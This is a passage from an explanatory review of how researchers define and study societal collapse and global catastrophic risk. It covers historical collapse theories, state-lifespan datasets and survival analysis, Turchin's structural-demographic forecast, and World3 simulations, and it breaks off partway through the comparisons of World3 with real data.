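# Societal Collapse and Global Catastrophic Risk from Emerging Technology: How It Is Studied and How It Is Communicated

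## What counts as collapse, global catastrophe and existential risk

Historians have argued for centuries about why so many societies have broken up, but the study of disasters that could strike all of humanity at once is much younger. *Societal collapse* is a rapid, lasting and large loss of a society's political organisation, economic complexity or population. *Global catastrophic risk* is the possibility of an event that severely harms people across the world. *Existential risk* is the possibility of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

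The western Roman Empire is the standard case of collapse. It broke up in the fifth century, and the city of Rome did not regain its peak population until the 1930s, but life went on in China and the Americas. A pandemic that killed 500 million people today would be a global catastrophe, even though about 94 per cent of humanity would survive and every government might remain standing. Human extinction would be an existential catastrophe because nobody would be left to recover. The categories overlap in the most severe cases, so a worldwide collapse from which no one ever rebuilt would belong to all three.

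### Definitions of collapse

Archaeologists have never settled on one definition of collapse. *Theories and Models* (Roman, 2023) starts from the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's definition, which is a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. Historians and excavators can look for traces of this complexity, such as specialised occupations, monumental building, trade, law, and a single government over a large territory, and they infer a collapse when these shrink or vanish.

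Jehn (2023), in *Mapping out collapse research*, collects several other definitions. Jared Diamond, the geographer, includes a drastic fall in population and requires the loss to cover a considerable area for an extended time. For Ronald Faulseit, an archaeologist, the fragmentation of a political apparatus is enough. Ugo Bardi requires the decline to be unexpected and ruinous as well as fast. The choice of definition changes which cases count as collapse. The Soviet Union plainly collapsed under Faulseit's definition, but whether it did under Diamond's is debatable. Some writers deny that the Maya collapsed and speak of a transformation. Jehn regards this as mostly semantics, since both camps accept that the Maya lost complexity and disagree only about whether the loss was quick, big and permanent enough. That seems right about the Maya, but the definition still matters for calculating a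 base rate (how often a kind of event has happened in the past, used as a starting estimate of its probability), which requires a rule for which events to count.

Collapse is not obviously bad. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo point out in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* that if the word means only that a system of government broke up, then the colonial empires of the mid-twentieth century collapsed, and most people are glad they did. They prefer to define collapse as the loss of a society's collective capacity to meet basic needs. Luke Kemp, a researcher on collapse at Cambridge, has argued that many ordinary people lived better after a coercive state fell, because they had paid it taxes and depended on it for little. Jehn accepts this for much of the past but doubts that it holds today, because few people could now feed themselves if the systems around them stopped.

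### How many deaths make a global catastrophe

Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the book that brought the term into use, loosely described a global catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They also gave a rough threshold, which Baum (2009), in a review, reports as 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Later writers found this low. In 2016 a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, set the threshold at a tenth of the world's population. Kemp and several co-authors proposed a quarter in 2022, and added that critical systems such as food supply must suffer severe disruption within years or decades.

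With a little over eight billion people alive, those thresholds are 10 million, about 820 million and about two billion deaths. The gap between them affects which past events count as examples to learn from. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, compares past pandemics with the ten per cent threshold. COVID-19 killed about 7 million people by the official count and up to 20 million by higher estimates, so whether it passes even the lowest threshold on deaths alone depends on the estimate. The 1918 influenza passes the lowest threshold but not the ten per cent one, since it killed at most 100 million people, or 5.4 per cent of humanity.

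The Black Death, the worst pandemic on record, is the best candidate for a historical event that killed more than ten per cent of the world's population, but estimates of its toll conflict. Sundaram and Mani say it killed more than half of the global population. A Happier World, a video channel summarising a chapter by the philosopher William MacAskill, says it killed about a tenth, including between a quarter and a half of Europeans. The lower figure is far more plausible, because a plague that killed no more than half of Europeans and never reached the Americas cannot have killed most of humanity. That figure puts the Black Death roughly at the ten per cent threshold.

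Sundaram and Mani call the ten per cent figure arbitrary, and nobody seems to disagree. In 2014, the risk analyst Seth Baum and the earth-system modeller Itsuki Handoh proposed a definition without a numerical threshold. They define a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and pushes it into a much worse state. This definition is closer to what people care about but much harder to apply.

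### What "existential" adds

Bostrom introduced the term existential risk in 2002 for a risk that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers a collapse with no recovery and a dictatorship that never ends. Bostrom's fuller account of 2013 also includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest attainable control over nature. Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out in *Democratising Risk* that, on this account, if humanity lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years without major new technology, that would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction by nuclear war.

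The philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition of an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, leaves open what that potential is. In 2015 Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt had suggested defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a world dictatorship takes power and will very probably last forever, but later falls by luck. Its rise is an existential catastrophe under the 2015 definition, because most of the expected value was lost when it took power, but not under Bostrom's, which requires the loss to be permanent. Sundaram and Mani don't refer to value or humanity's potential. They define an existential risk as the potential for a hazard to cause human extinction or an irreversible worldwide collapse.

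### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

These definitions all describe outcomes. Disaster researchers use three other terms to describe how those outcomes come about. The *hazard* is the harmful event, *exposure* is the people and systems it reaches, and *vulnerability* is how easily they are damaged.

An imaginary country imports half its grain from a single exporter. Drought ruins the exporter's harvest, and the government there bans grain exports for six months. The drought is the hazard. The importing country is exposed to it through trade, even though the drought doesn't reach its own fields. Over the six months it loses three months' worth of grain. The country is vulnerable if it has only one month's worth in store and cannot afford to buy elsewhere, because it then runs two months short and people go hungry.

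A second country with the same imports faces the same hazard and has the same exposure, but it keeps three months' grain in store and has no shortage. A third country differs from the first only in its exposure. It spreads its purchases evenly over five exporters, so it loses only about 18 days' worth of grain to the ban, which one month's stores can cover. Disaster researchers often write risk as a product of these factors because when any one of them is close to zero, the risk is too, however bad the drought.

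The same reasoning applies at a global scale. If other exporters see prices jump and ban exports too, a regional drought can become a world food crisis even if the drought doesn't spread. Jehn's *What could go wrong?*, an overview of published lists of catastrophes, describes a 2023 United Nations report that selected ten of 302 known hazards as capable of escalating to global catastrophe, but only in combination with matching vulnerabilities and exposures. Volcanic aerosols were on the list because they can cool the planet and cut harvests.

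Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, scholars of disaster law and policy, argued in 2018 that a modest hazard could lead to an existential catastrophe if the society it struck were fragile enough. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) conclude from this that guarding against only the big hazards may create an illusion of security. A world that prevented nuclear war could still fall to social strife or ecosystem failure decades later. This is a fair criticism of any method that lists dangers one by one and gives each a probability. It also makes the subject much harder to study, because the number of possible combinations of hazard and fragility has no obvious limit.

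### Two research traditions

The interest in vulnerability came partly from people who study the past. Ibn Khaldun wrote in 1377 that dynasties lose their social cohesion as they grow and give way to more united groups from the periphery. Edward Gibbon blamed the fall of Rome on a loss of civic virtue, an explanation that scholars now mostly reject. Twentieth-century archaeologists looked for explanations in resources, class conflict and the burdens of complexity. More recently, Peter Turchin and others have built large historical databases to test such ideas. All of them ask why a particular society, or a type of society, collapsed.

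The other tradition began with the idea that humanity could end. Beard and Torres trace it through nineteenth-century fiction, including Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), to the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb and then warned against it. Those scientists mostly worried about one danger at a time. Beard and Torres date the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which treated all such dangers as one category. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, and by 2014 a Cambridge centre, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Future of Life Institute had also been founded.

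Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three overlapping waves. Researchers in the first were openly transhumanist, meaning they hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. The second wave grew with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and brought in most of the funding. Researchers in the third draw on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and treat catastrophe as a product of complex systems.

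The traditions met in this third wave. Roman's chapter on why societies collapse appears in an introductory textbook on existential risk. *How Worlds Collapse*, a 2023 collection, includes a chapter by Tainter on how scholars explain collapse and one by Haydn Belfield on how collapse relates to existential risk. Belfield summarised his chapter beneath the post from A Happier World, judging that a collapse was unlikely to end in extinction or prove unrecoverable, though neither could be ruled out. He thought it more important to ask which political and ethical systems would dominate a world that had recovered.

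### The size and topics of the field

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) carried out the first systematic count of this literature in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly publications, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They then used software to cluster the documents by how much their reference lists overlapped, a method called bibliographic coupling. A shared reference counted for less if many papers cited it, which kept a few famous works from linking otherwise unrelated papers. After reading titles and abstracts, the researchers removed the clusters that used "existential risk" in some other sense, such as the danger to a single patient or industry. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

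Output grew from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. The clusters cover foundations, artificial intelligence, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnology. AI accounts for about a quarter of publications in a typical year, and climate change for slightly less. Authors in the United States and Britain produce around 60 per cent of the work, and about three quarters of the authors are men, judging by first names.

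Nuclear war has no cluster of its own because Jehn and colleagues counted papers that use two particular phrases. Specialists on nuclear war were at work long before anyone coined either phrase, and they rarely use them. The search also misses much technical work on AI safety, because researchers often post it on internet forums. Roughly half of the documents shared too few references with the rest to enter the network and had to be reviewed by hand. The figures describe a community that shares a vocabulary, and they understate the research on the dangers themselves. Jehn and colleagues also found few explicit links to the literature on societal collapse, which suggests that the field has had little contact with the historians so far.

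### The dispute over the field's outlook

Cremer and Kemp worked at the Oxford and Cambridge centres when they published their critique. They argued that the field's most influential strand, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", depends on three uncommon beliefs: transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being, including by bringing more happy people into existence. Strong longtermism is the view that, in at least some situations, we should choose whatever has the best expected effects on the far future.

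Some arithmetic shows why these beliefs matter. Bostrom once supposed that the future could hold 10⁵⁴ years of conscious life, most of it in computer simulations, and gave this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right. That still leaves 10⁵² expected years. Reducing the risk of losing them by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point (10⁻²⁰) would therefore gain 10³² expected years. Everyone now alive has a few hundred billion years left to live in total, or less than 10¹². By this reasoning, almost any reduction in existential risk, however small, outweighs almost anything one could do for living people. Beard and Torres note that a critic can treat this conclusion as a reason to reject the premises.

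Cremer and Kemp argue that a field which speaks for humanity should not rest on a view that few people hold, though they do not claim that the three beliefs are false. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also fear that stakes of this size could justify dangerous emergency measures. They propose separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of what an ideal future would contain, and giving the public more say over policy.

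Defenders reply that to support preventing extinction, people need only believe that the future may hold a great deal of value and that we have some duty to protect it. Ord also appeals to obligations between generations, and Baum has argued that most measures against global catastrophe are worth taking for the sake of people alive in the near future. Cremer and Kemp answer that such reasons explain why people with many different moral views should care about extinction, but not why any of them should accept strong longtermism.

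Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different things. People can want to stop a pandemic that could kill a billion people without holding any theory of posthuman value. The critique is strongest where the definition refers to humanity's "potential", because saying what would destroy that potential requires some view of what humanity ought to become. It also has force when researchers rank dangers, since a person who gives future generations little weight will see much less difference between a disaster that kills 90 per cent of people and one that kills everyone.

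Cremer wrote in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* that the paper's authors had lost friends and mentors over it, and that people had argued about whether funders would turn away from them and their institutions. This is one party's account, but Beard and Torres raise a similar worry that researchers may have censored their own criticism for fear of losing support.

### Events without a record

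Studying an ordinary danger starts with counting past cases, as insurers count house fires. Students of collapse can also count cases, because many states have fallen, though scholars disagree about which ones belong on the list. Above the ten per cent threshold, the only cases are the Black Death and perhaps a very ancient fall in human numbers that some researchers link to the eruption of Mount Toba in Indonesia and others dispute. Kemp and his co-authors chose their threshold of a quarter to mark off catastrophes without historical precedent, so no past event meets it. There can be no recorded case of human extinction, because people must survive to keep a record.

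Emerging technologies, such as advanced AI and synthetic biology, widen the gap because their powers are still growing and nobody yet knows their worst effects from experience. Even the smaller disasters of the past may be a poor guide to them. Researchers cannot observe the catastrophe itself, so they study other things and reason from them. Historians study states that had no power grids, and modellers simulate famines. Forecasters estimate the probability of events nobody has seen, while engineers test today's AI systems for signs of what later ones might do.

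## Evidence from past societies

Scholars study past collapses in two main ways. Some examine a single society, such as Rome or the Maya, and ask why it fell. Others collect the dates of hundreds of states and look for a pattern. A case study can trace causes in detail, but the society it examines may be unusual. A dataset is better at showing what usually happens, though it reduces each society to a few numbers chosen by the researchers.

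### Tainter and the cost of complexity

Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) gives a single explanation for the collapse of societies as different as the western Roman Empire and the Maya. Societies usually solve problems, such as feeding their cities or holding off their neighbours, by becoming more complex. They add officials, specialists, rules and infrastructure, all of which need upkeep. A city that builds sewers, for example, has to keep inspecting and repairing them. Upkeep takes energy, which in a farming society mostly means food and labour.

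People also tend to choose the easiest solutions first, so each later solution brings less benefit for the effort it takes. Eventually the society uses most of its surplus to maintain what it already has, and a drought or invasion that it would once have survived brings it down. It drops to a simpler level, where, as *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) explains, extra effort starts to bring substantial benefits again.

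Suppose a kingdom hires 100 officials, who consume 200 tonnes of grain a year and organise irrigation that adds 1,000 tonnes to the annual harvest. Each further hundred consumes the same amount but has to water poorer land, so the second hundred adds only 500 tonnes and the third only 100. The return on each tonne consumed falls from 5 tonnes to 2.5 and then to 0.5. The kingdom's yearly surplus from the irrigation rises from 800 tonnes to 1,100 with the second hundred, then drops to 1,000 with the third, leaving less to spare in a bad year.

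The example also exposes a gap in the theory, because a sensible ruler would never hire the third hundred. Tainter needs to explain why societies keep adding complexity after it stops being worthwhile. Perhaps officials protect their own posts, or nobody can see the total burden, but then much of the explanation is political.

In *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018) tried to give Tainter's theory a physical basis. In their model, energy passes from natural resources through the economy to a stock they call "bureaucracy", much as it passes up a food chain. Some runs declined fast enough to count as collapses, and production did not keep pace with the size of the bureaucracy. They took this as support for Tainter. The model does show that his argument is internally consistent, but showing that Rome fell this way would require measuring Roman complexity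 over time. *A dynamic network model of societal complexity and resilience* (2021), which also models Tainter's theory, acknowledges that such evidence is scarce.

### Diamond and Rapa Nui

Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) emphasizes environmental causes. He lists five factors: damage people do to their environment, changes in climate, hostile neighbours, the loss of trading partners, and the society's response to its problems. In his typical account, people clear forests and exhaust soils to feed a growing population, then harvests fall and hunger leads to fighting. Diamond thinks societies can avoid this if they see the danger and act.

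The geographer Karl Butzer thought Diamond gave the environment too much weight. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo accused him of misrepresenting the historical evidence. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) objects that four of Diamond's five historical cases were small, isolated communities and therefore poor guides to a connected world.

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, is the most famous of the five. According to the "ecocide" theory, its people cut down their trees while their numbers grew to about 15,000, then famine, war and even cannibalism followed, and the population crashed in the 1600s. European visitors in the 1700s guessed that 1,500 to 3,000 people lived there, which would mean only 10 to 20 per cent had survived.

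Those visitors' guesses also fit a different history, in which a small group of settlers grew slowly and never came close to 15,000. To tell the two histories apart, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains collectors had taken to Paris in the 1870s and 1930s. When a population shrinks to a few survivors, everyone born later descends from the same few people, and their DNA carries traces of this for many generations. A crash in the 1600s should therefore have been visible in the DNA of these 15 people, most of whom probably lived in the 1800s.

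The researchers first estimated how the island's *effective population size*, roughly the number of people who pass on their genes, had changed over 100 generations. It was lowest about 800 years before the 15 people were born, near the time when Polynesians settled the island, and then rose steadily. Because more than one history can produce the same curve, they also simulated the population with and without a second crash in the 1600s and compared the results with the real genomes. Simulations with no second crash fitted best, and those in which half or more of the population died did not fit.

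The test could still have missed a smaller decline. The genomes also cannot show how much damage people did to the island, and Moreno-Mayar and colleagues accept that the forest disappeared, probably in part because of rats the settlers brought. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, a 2021 study, supports their finding with a different kind of evidence. It used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough guide to how many people lived there. The study had too few dates to tell whether forest loss or climate had slowed population growth, but none of its models showed a crash before Europeans came.

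Rapa Nui did lose nearly all its people later. Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the population in the 1860s, and smallpox then reduced the islanders to about 110. Diamond's mechanism may still have operated elsewhere, but the evidence does not support its best-known example, which writers used for decades as a warning to the whole planet.

### Building a dataset of dead states

Researchers can address the weakness of single cases by studying many states together. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes a list of more than 440 states with their start and end dates, from the first Egyptian dynasties in 3100 BCE to 2021. Kemp and an assistant, Oscar Rousham, merged several surveys of empires, an encyclopedia, a modern database of wars and the Seshat databank of world history, then added 22 states, mostly Chinese and Korean.

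To be included in the dataset, a state needed an apparatus that could impose rules, institutions that did not depend on one ruler's charisma, and continuous rule over more than one city. Kemp considered how far experts agreed. Where they disagreed about dates, he recorded the earliest and latest credible ones. He excluded 30 candidates because their dates were too uncertain or because it was unclear whether they were states. These include the Maya and Rapa Nui, so the largest dataset on collapse lacks two of the most famous cases in the literature.

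Deciding what counts as a state's death is harder. Kemp followed the periods that historians commonly use, so he counts the Roman Republic as ending when it became an empire, and a Chinese dynasty as ending when a general seized the throne. Either event could happen without destroying cities or causing food shortages. CSER, the Cambridge centre where Kemp built the dataset, describes a stricter version in which a state dies only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. By that rule, Rome survived the end of the Republic. CSER warns users that neither version separates real collapses from changes of government.

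A similar problem arises in Seshat, which divides the Roman Republic into early, middle and late entries. Counting these as separate states would turn one lifespan of nearly five centuries into three shorter ones. *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (2022) joined them into one because Roman culture and institutions carried over from each period to the next, but it treated Rome's takeover of Egypt as a true break.

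### Whether states grow fragile with age

With a list of lifespans, researchers can ask whether old states are more likely to end than young ones. They use *survival analysis*, a method that medical statisticians apply to patients. Its central quantity is the *hazard rate*, which is the chance that a state will end in a given period if it has lasted until then. (This is a statistical term and has nothing to do with hazards such as droughts.)

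Suppose 1,000 states begin on the same day and the hazard rate is constant, with 20 per cent of the surviving states ending in each half-century. In the first half-century 200 end, leaving 800. Another 160 end in the second and 128 in the third. The number falls only because fewer states remain, and a state aged 100 is in no more danger than a new one. If the hazard rate instead rises from 10 per cent to 20 and then 30, the numbers are 100, 180 and 216, so few states end early and most of the endings are concentrated later.

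An earlier study by Samuel Arbesman had found that the risk of ending stayed constant with age in 42 empires. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and five colleagues, including Kemp, found a rising risk in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), published in *PNAS*. They analysed 324 pre-modern states from MOROS and, separately, 291 from Seshat. In both sets, the risk rose for about two centuries and then stayed level. According to the Santa Fe Institute's announcement of the study, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023), a person's risk of dying keeps doubling every six or seven years, while a state that survives the period of rising risk can last a very long time.

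A state's risk of collapse stops rising at 200 years, but this is not the average lifespan, which Kemp puts at 326 years for all states and 155 for empires of more than a million square kilometres. Roman describes the idea that the longer human institutions have lasted, the longer they can expect to last. The rising risk during states' first two centuries counts against this idea, at least for states of that age.

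The team found a similar pattern in Europe, China and the Americas. The pattern persisted when they left out dynasties, which often end because of family quarrels, according to an article by Kemp and his co-authors that the Bangladesh Post reprinted as *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*. They suspect that inequality, conflict within the elite and damage to the land build up over time, until a shock that a young state would survive destroys an old one. They also cite the Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest, who went through crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (Curry, 2024) reports that each recovery was slower than the one before. But MOROS contains dates and little information about causes, so the survival analysis cannot show which of these processes, if any, was at work.

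A simpler explanation for the whole pattern could be that short-lived states are missing from the data. A state that lasted 15 years may have left no coins, inscriptions or palaces. Historians may have classed it as a revolt, as they often do with England's eleven years as a republic. Seshat mostly samples societies once a century, so it can miss a short-lived state. In *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, Wand (2024) asked what would happen if the true risk were constant but short-lived states were likely to go unrecorded.

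Missing records of short-lived states can make a constant risk seem to rise with age. In the example of 1,000 imaginary states, the risk of ending stays at 20 per cent in every half-century. If historians have no record of 70 per cent of the states that ended in their first half-century, or of 30 per cent of those that ended in their second, they know of 812 states, of which 60 ended in the first half-century and 112 in the second. From these records they calculate a risk of 7 per cent in the first half-century, 15 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in each one after that. The risk seems to rise and then level off, as it does in the real data.

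Wand fitted a smooth version of this model to the data. On MOROS it did almost exactly as well as the ageing model, with the same number of adjustable parameters. On Seshat it did slightly worse but still reasonably well. He does not claim to have refuted Scheffer's team, who had acknowledged a bias against poorly documented states.

China's unusually full records might settle the matter, but the evidence there is mixed. Scheffer's team saw ageing in Chinese dynasties too, whereas an older study of 22 dynasties found a power law, a distribution in which short lifespans are the most common. The power law is closer to what we would expect if Wand's explanation were right and few states were missing from the record, but 22 dynasties are too few to decide the question. For now, the ageing of states is a reasonable hypothesis that cannot be confirmed from lifespans alone.

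### Turchin's forecast

Archaeologists and historians have filled the Seshat databank with coded facts about government, warfare, religion and technology in past societies, so that researchers can test general claims. *The people's history of collapse* (Jehn, 2025), for example, reports that the best predictors of hierarchy in the databank are a region's farm productivity and its adoption of new military techniques.

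Peter Turchin, one of Seshat's founders, is best known for *structural-demographic theory*, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone first proposed to explain revolutions. It separates triggers, such as a police killing or a bread shortage, from pressures that build up over decades. Nobody can forecast the triggers, but Turchin believes that researchers can measure the pressures. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, combine three of them in a formula:

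Political Stress Indicator = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

Mass mobilisation potential rises when wages fall behind output per head, when more people live in cities, and when more are in their twenties. Low wages leave a larger surplus for the rich, so more people enter the elite and compete for government posts, which have not increased to match. This competition raises elite mobilisation potential. Fiscal distress is the national debt as a share of the economy, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. The indicator multiplies these three measures together, so if each rises by half, the indicator is 3.4 times as high.

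In 2010 Turchin predicted in *Nature* that the coming decade would probably bring "growing instability" to America and western Europe. At the time, unrest in the big Western countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years. Turchin and Korotayev later checked the forecast against a database of political events that ran to 2018 and found that riots and anti-government demonstrations in the United States had both increased about tenfold. Unrest had also risen sharply in Britain, France, Italy and Spain. They finished this analysis in January 2020, before the pandemic and the protests over the killing of George Floyd.

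This prediction was published in advance, which is rare for a theory of history. It is less clear how much it proves, because Turchin gave no probability and did not say how large a rise would count. He also helped to assess his own forecast, using measures that he and Korotayev chose because revolutions and purges are too rare in rich democracies to analyse. The theory is meant to explain revolutions, civil wars and the breakdown of states, but most of the increase was in peaceful protest. In the United States, demonstrations outnumbered riots by five to one after 2010.

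Compilers of such databases rely on newspapers, whose coverage changes over time, so Turchin and Korotayev compared their figures for American riots with an independent count. Both counts showed the same broad trend, but the comparison stopped in 2010, just before the rise that would support the forecast.

Perhaps most awkwardly for the forecast, protest surged at about the same time in three other countries, although researchers had built full models only for the United States and Britain. The same pressures could have been building in all five countries, but a shared cause, such as the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis or the arrival of social media, could equally have set off the protests, and the formula leaves out influences from abroad. Turchin also expected trouble around 2020 because he believes that American violence peaks every 50 years or so, as it did around 1870, 1920 and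 1970. The forecast could have come true because of that cycle even if the formula were wrong.

Turchin and Korotayev rely mainly on historical evidence. Researchers have applied the theory in detail to about twenty crises, from the fall of the Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt, and Turchin and Korotayev say the data support it. But a list of crises does not show how often the pressure rose without a crisis following, which is what anyone using the indicator as a warning most needs to know. A newer Seshat project, CrisisDB, records how societies fared in their crises, including those that avoided the worst outcomes. Daniel Hoyer and colleagues, who work on it, found in 2024 that they could not explain survival by any small set of factors.

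### *Goliath's Curse* and the people under the state

Kemp's book is an ambitious recent attempt to combine case studies with data. He uses "Goliath" to mean a society made up of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. Goliaths arise where rulers can see, steal and store a resource such as grain, people cannot easily leave, and a few control the weapons. As Jehn summarises the theory, the rulers then take more and more, and growing inequality brings corruption and feuding within the elite. These weaken the society until almost any shock can make it collapse.

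Kemp thus includes Turchin's rival elites and declining returns on energy in his account, and treats inequality as the root cause of collapse. His cases range from Rome to Cahokia, a city of pyramids on the Mississippi where priests sacrificed young women. Cahokia lost half its people within fifty years and was empty about a century later. But nearly every large pre-modern state was grossly unequal, including the ones that lasted a thousand years. To explain why one state fell after 80 years and another after 800, Kemp needs measurements of inequality over time for both, and nobody has these for most of the past.

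His argument is stronger when he asks who wrote the history of collapse. Until recently most people could not write, and scribes worked for the rich. When the Old Kingdom of Egypt broke up around 2181 BCE, a provincial governor named Ankhtifi had his tomb inscribed with a claim that people were so hungry they ate their children. Archaeologists have found signs of drought but little evidence of mass starvation, and the tombs of ordinary Egyptians became richer. In a poem from the period, the speaker complains that a man who once could not afford a coffin now owns a tomb.

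Kemp's modern example is Somalia, whose dictatorship fell in 1991. Ten years later, deaths in childbirth were down by 30 per cent and infant deaths by 24 per cent. On most measures Somalia had improved relative to its neighbours Kenya, Ethiopia and Djibouti, though schooling had got worse. But comparing conditions before the collapse with those ten years later leaves out the war and famine of the early 1990s, which killed a great many Somalis.

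The evidence from Rome is even harder to interpret. Skeletons suggest that people grew taller after the western empire fell, and Kemp's supporters sometimes treat this as proof that they lived better without it. A reader replying to Jehn pointed to a 2019 study by Willem Jongman and colleagues, which found the same change in height but also found that diet and other measures of well-being moved in the opposite direction. The study attributes the shorter heights under the empire to disease, which spread easily because towns were crowded and traded a lot with each other. If so, the later increase in height is weak evidence that people benefited from the end of oppression.

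Archaeologists cannot tell from burials how many people died in a collapse. The people of an abandoned city may have died, or they may have moved to farms that left almost no remains. The safest conclusion is that the effects of collapse varied with place and class. A woman born in Roman Britain in 360 who lived to sixty would have seen towns, coins and soldiers disappear, while a landowner in southern Gaul might have noticed little change except in who collected his taxes.

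### From many states to one world

Some of this probably carries over to the present. Elites still compete for power, and governments still run up debts and lose public trust. People also still depend on a few crops, with wheat, rice and maize supplying about two-thirds of the world's food energy. The general lesson that a shock does more damage to a weakened society fits what disaster researchers have learned about vulnerability.

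The numbers from past societies apply much less well to modern ones. No state in the survival analysis had antibiotics, power stations or nuclear weapons, and Tainter himself thought innovation could postpone the decline in returns on complexity. Modern societies also depend on far more energy. Kemp estimates that a European hunter-gatherer in the ice age captured about 4,000 calories of energy a day in all forms, while a modern European uses 230,000. More than half of humanity lives in cities, which past collapses hit hardest. Kemp thinks many past collapses were a blessing, but he expects the next one to be far grimmer.

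Jehn argues that hardly any state has collapsed for good in recent times because others step in with loans, trade or troops when one begins to fail. But ties between states can also spread damage. In 2011, floods in Thailand closed factories on several continents because manufacturers kept less than a month's supply of parts.

The closest ancient parallel to a worldwide collapse is the end of the Late Bronze Age. Egypt, the Hittites, Mycenaean Greece and their neighbours depended on one another for goods such as tin, and around 1200 BCE this network collapsed within a century. It covered only the eastern Mediterranean and the Near East, and people elsewhere carried on. After every recorded collapse, traders, conquerors or refugees from unaffected regions could bring back what had been lost, which would be impossible if the collapse were worldwide.

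Nobody can convert the rate at which states collapse into a probability of global collapse, because that probability depends almost entirely on how failure spreads from one state to the next, and historians have no record of failure spreading across the whole planet. Suppose that each of the 205 states Kemp counts today had a 20 per cent chance of collapsing in the next half-century. If their fates were independent, about 41 would collapse, and the chance of losing all 205 would be around 1 in 10¹⁴³. If they were so tightly linked that they stood or fell together, that chance would be 20 per cent.

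## Computer models of global breakdown

Researchers can use computers to simulate a worldwide collapse, which historians have never been able to study. They specify how the parts of the world affect one another, set the starting values and let the computer calculate what follows. The most famous model, World3, simulates a world economy running into physical limits. Later modellers have simulated how smoke from a nuclear war could lead to famine, and how one failure spreads through trade and infrastructure.

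### World3 and overshoot

World3 is the model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at MIT wrote for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems. It has five linked sectors: population, industrial capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution. Each contains *stocks*, amounts that build up or run down, such as the number of people or the ore left in the ground. *Flows*, such as births, deaths and mining, change the stocks. According to *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025), the model has 12 state variables, the quantities that describe the simulated world at any moment. A run covers the years 1900 to 2100.

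In this model, two feedback loops make population and industry grow exponentially. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later, and factories produce the machines for more factories. Other loops slow growth, because farmland and ore are finite and pollution does damage. These loops take effect late, so growth overshoots the limits and ends in a crash instead of levelling off.

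Suppose an island's fields can feed 1,000 people and its population grows by 3 per cent a year. If families had fewer children as soon as food ran short, the population would level off at about 1,000. If they responded to conditions from 20 years earlier, the population would keep growing for another two decades and reach about 1,800, with people living on stored food and overworked soil. It would then fall painfully back to 1,000. But if overwork had ruined a third of the fields by then, the island could support only about 670 people. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) describes a much simpler model that always settles into a steady state when growth responds to waste at once, and warns that delays may destabilise it.

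In World3's "standard run", which continues the trends of the time, industry has to devote more and more capital to extracting the remaining resources. It then cannot replace worn-out machines, farms lose the industrial supplies they depend on, food runs short and deaths rise. When the modellers tried to prevent this by holding population constant after 1975, industry kept growing until it ran out of resources and collapsed suddenly. When they doubled the resources and added recycling, pollution caused the collapse instead. Resilience's *Discovering limits to growth* describes a run that combined these measures with pollution control, higher crop yields and perfect birth control, and still ended in a downturn. Only runs in which both population and industrial output stopped growing were stable.

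### Fifty years of comparisons

Graham Turner compared the scenarios with real data in 2008 and again in 2012, and both times the standard run fitted best. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used a later version of the model and found that two other scenarios fitted best. One was the collapse from pollution. In the other, technology improves so much that population levels off and the steep declines come only near the end of the century.

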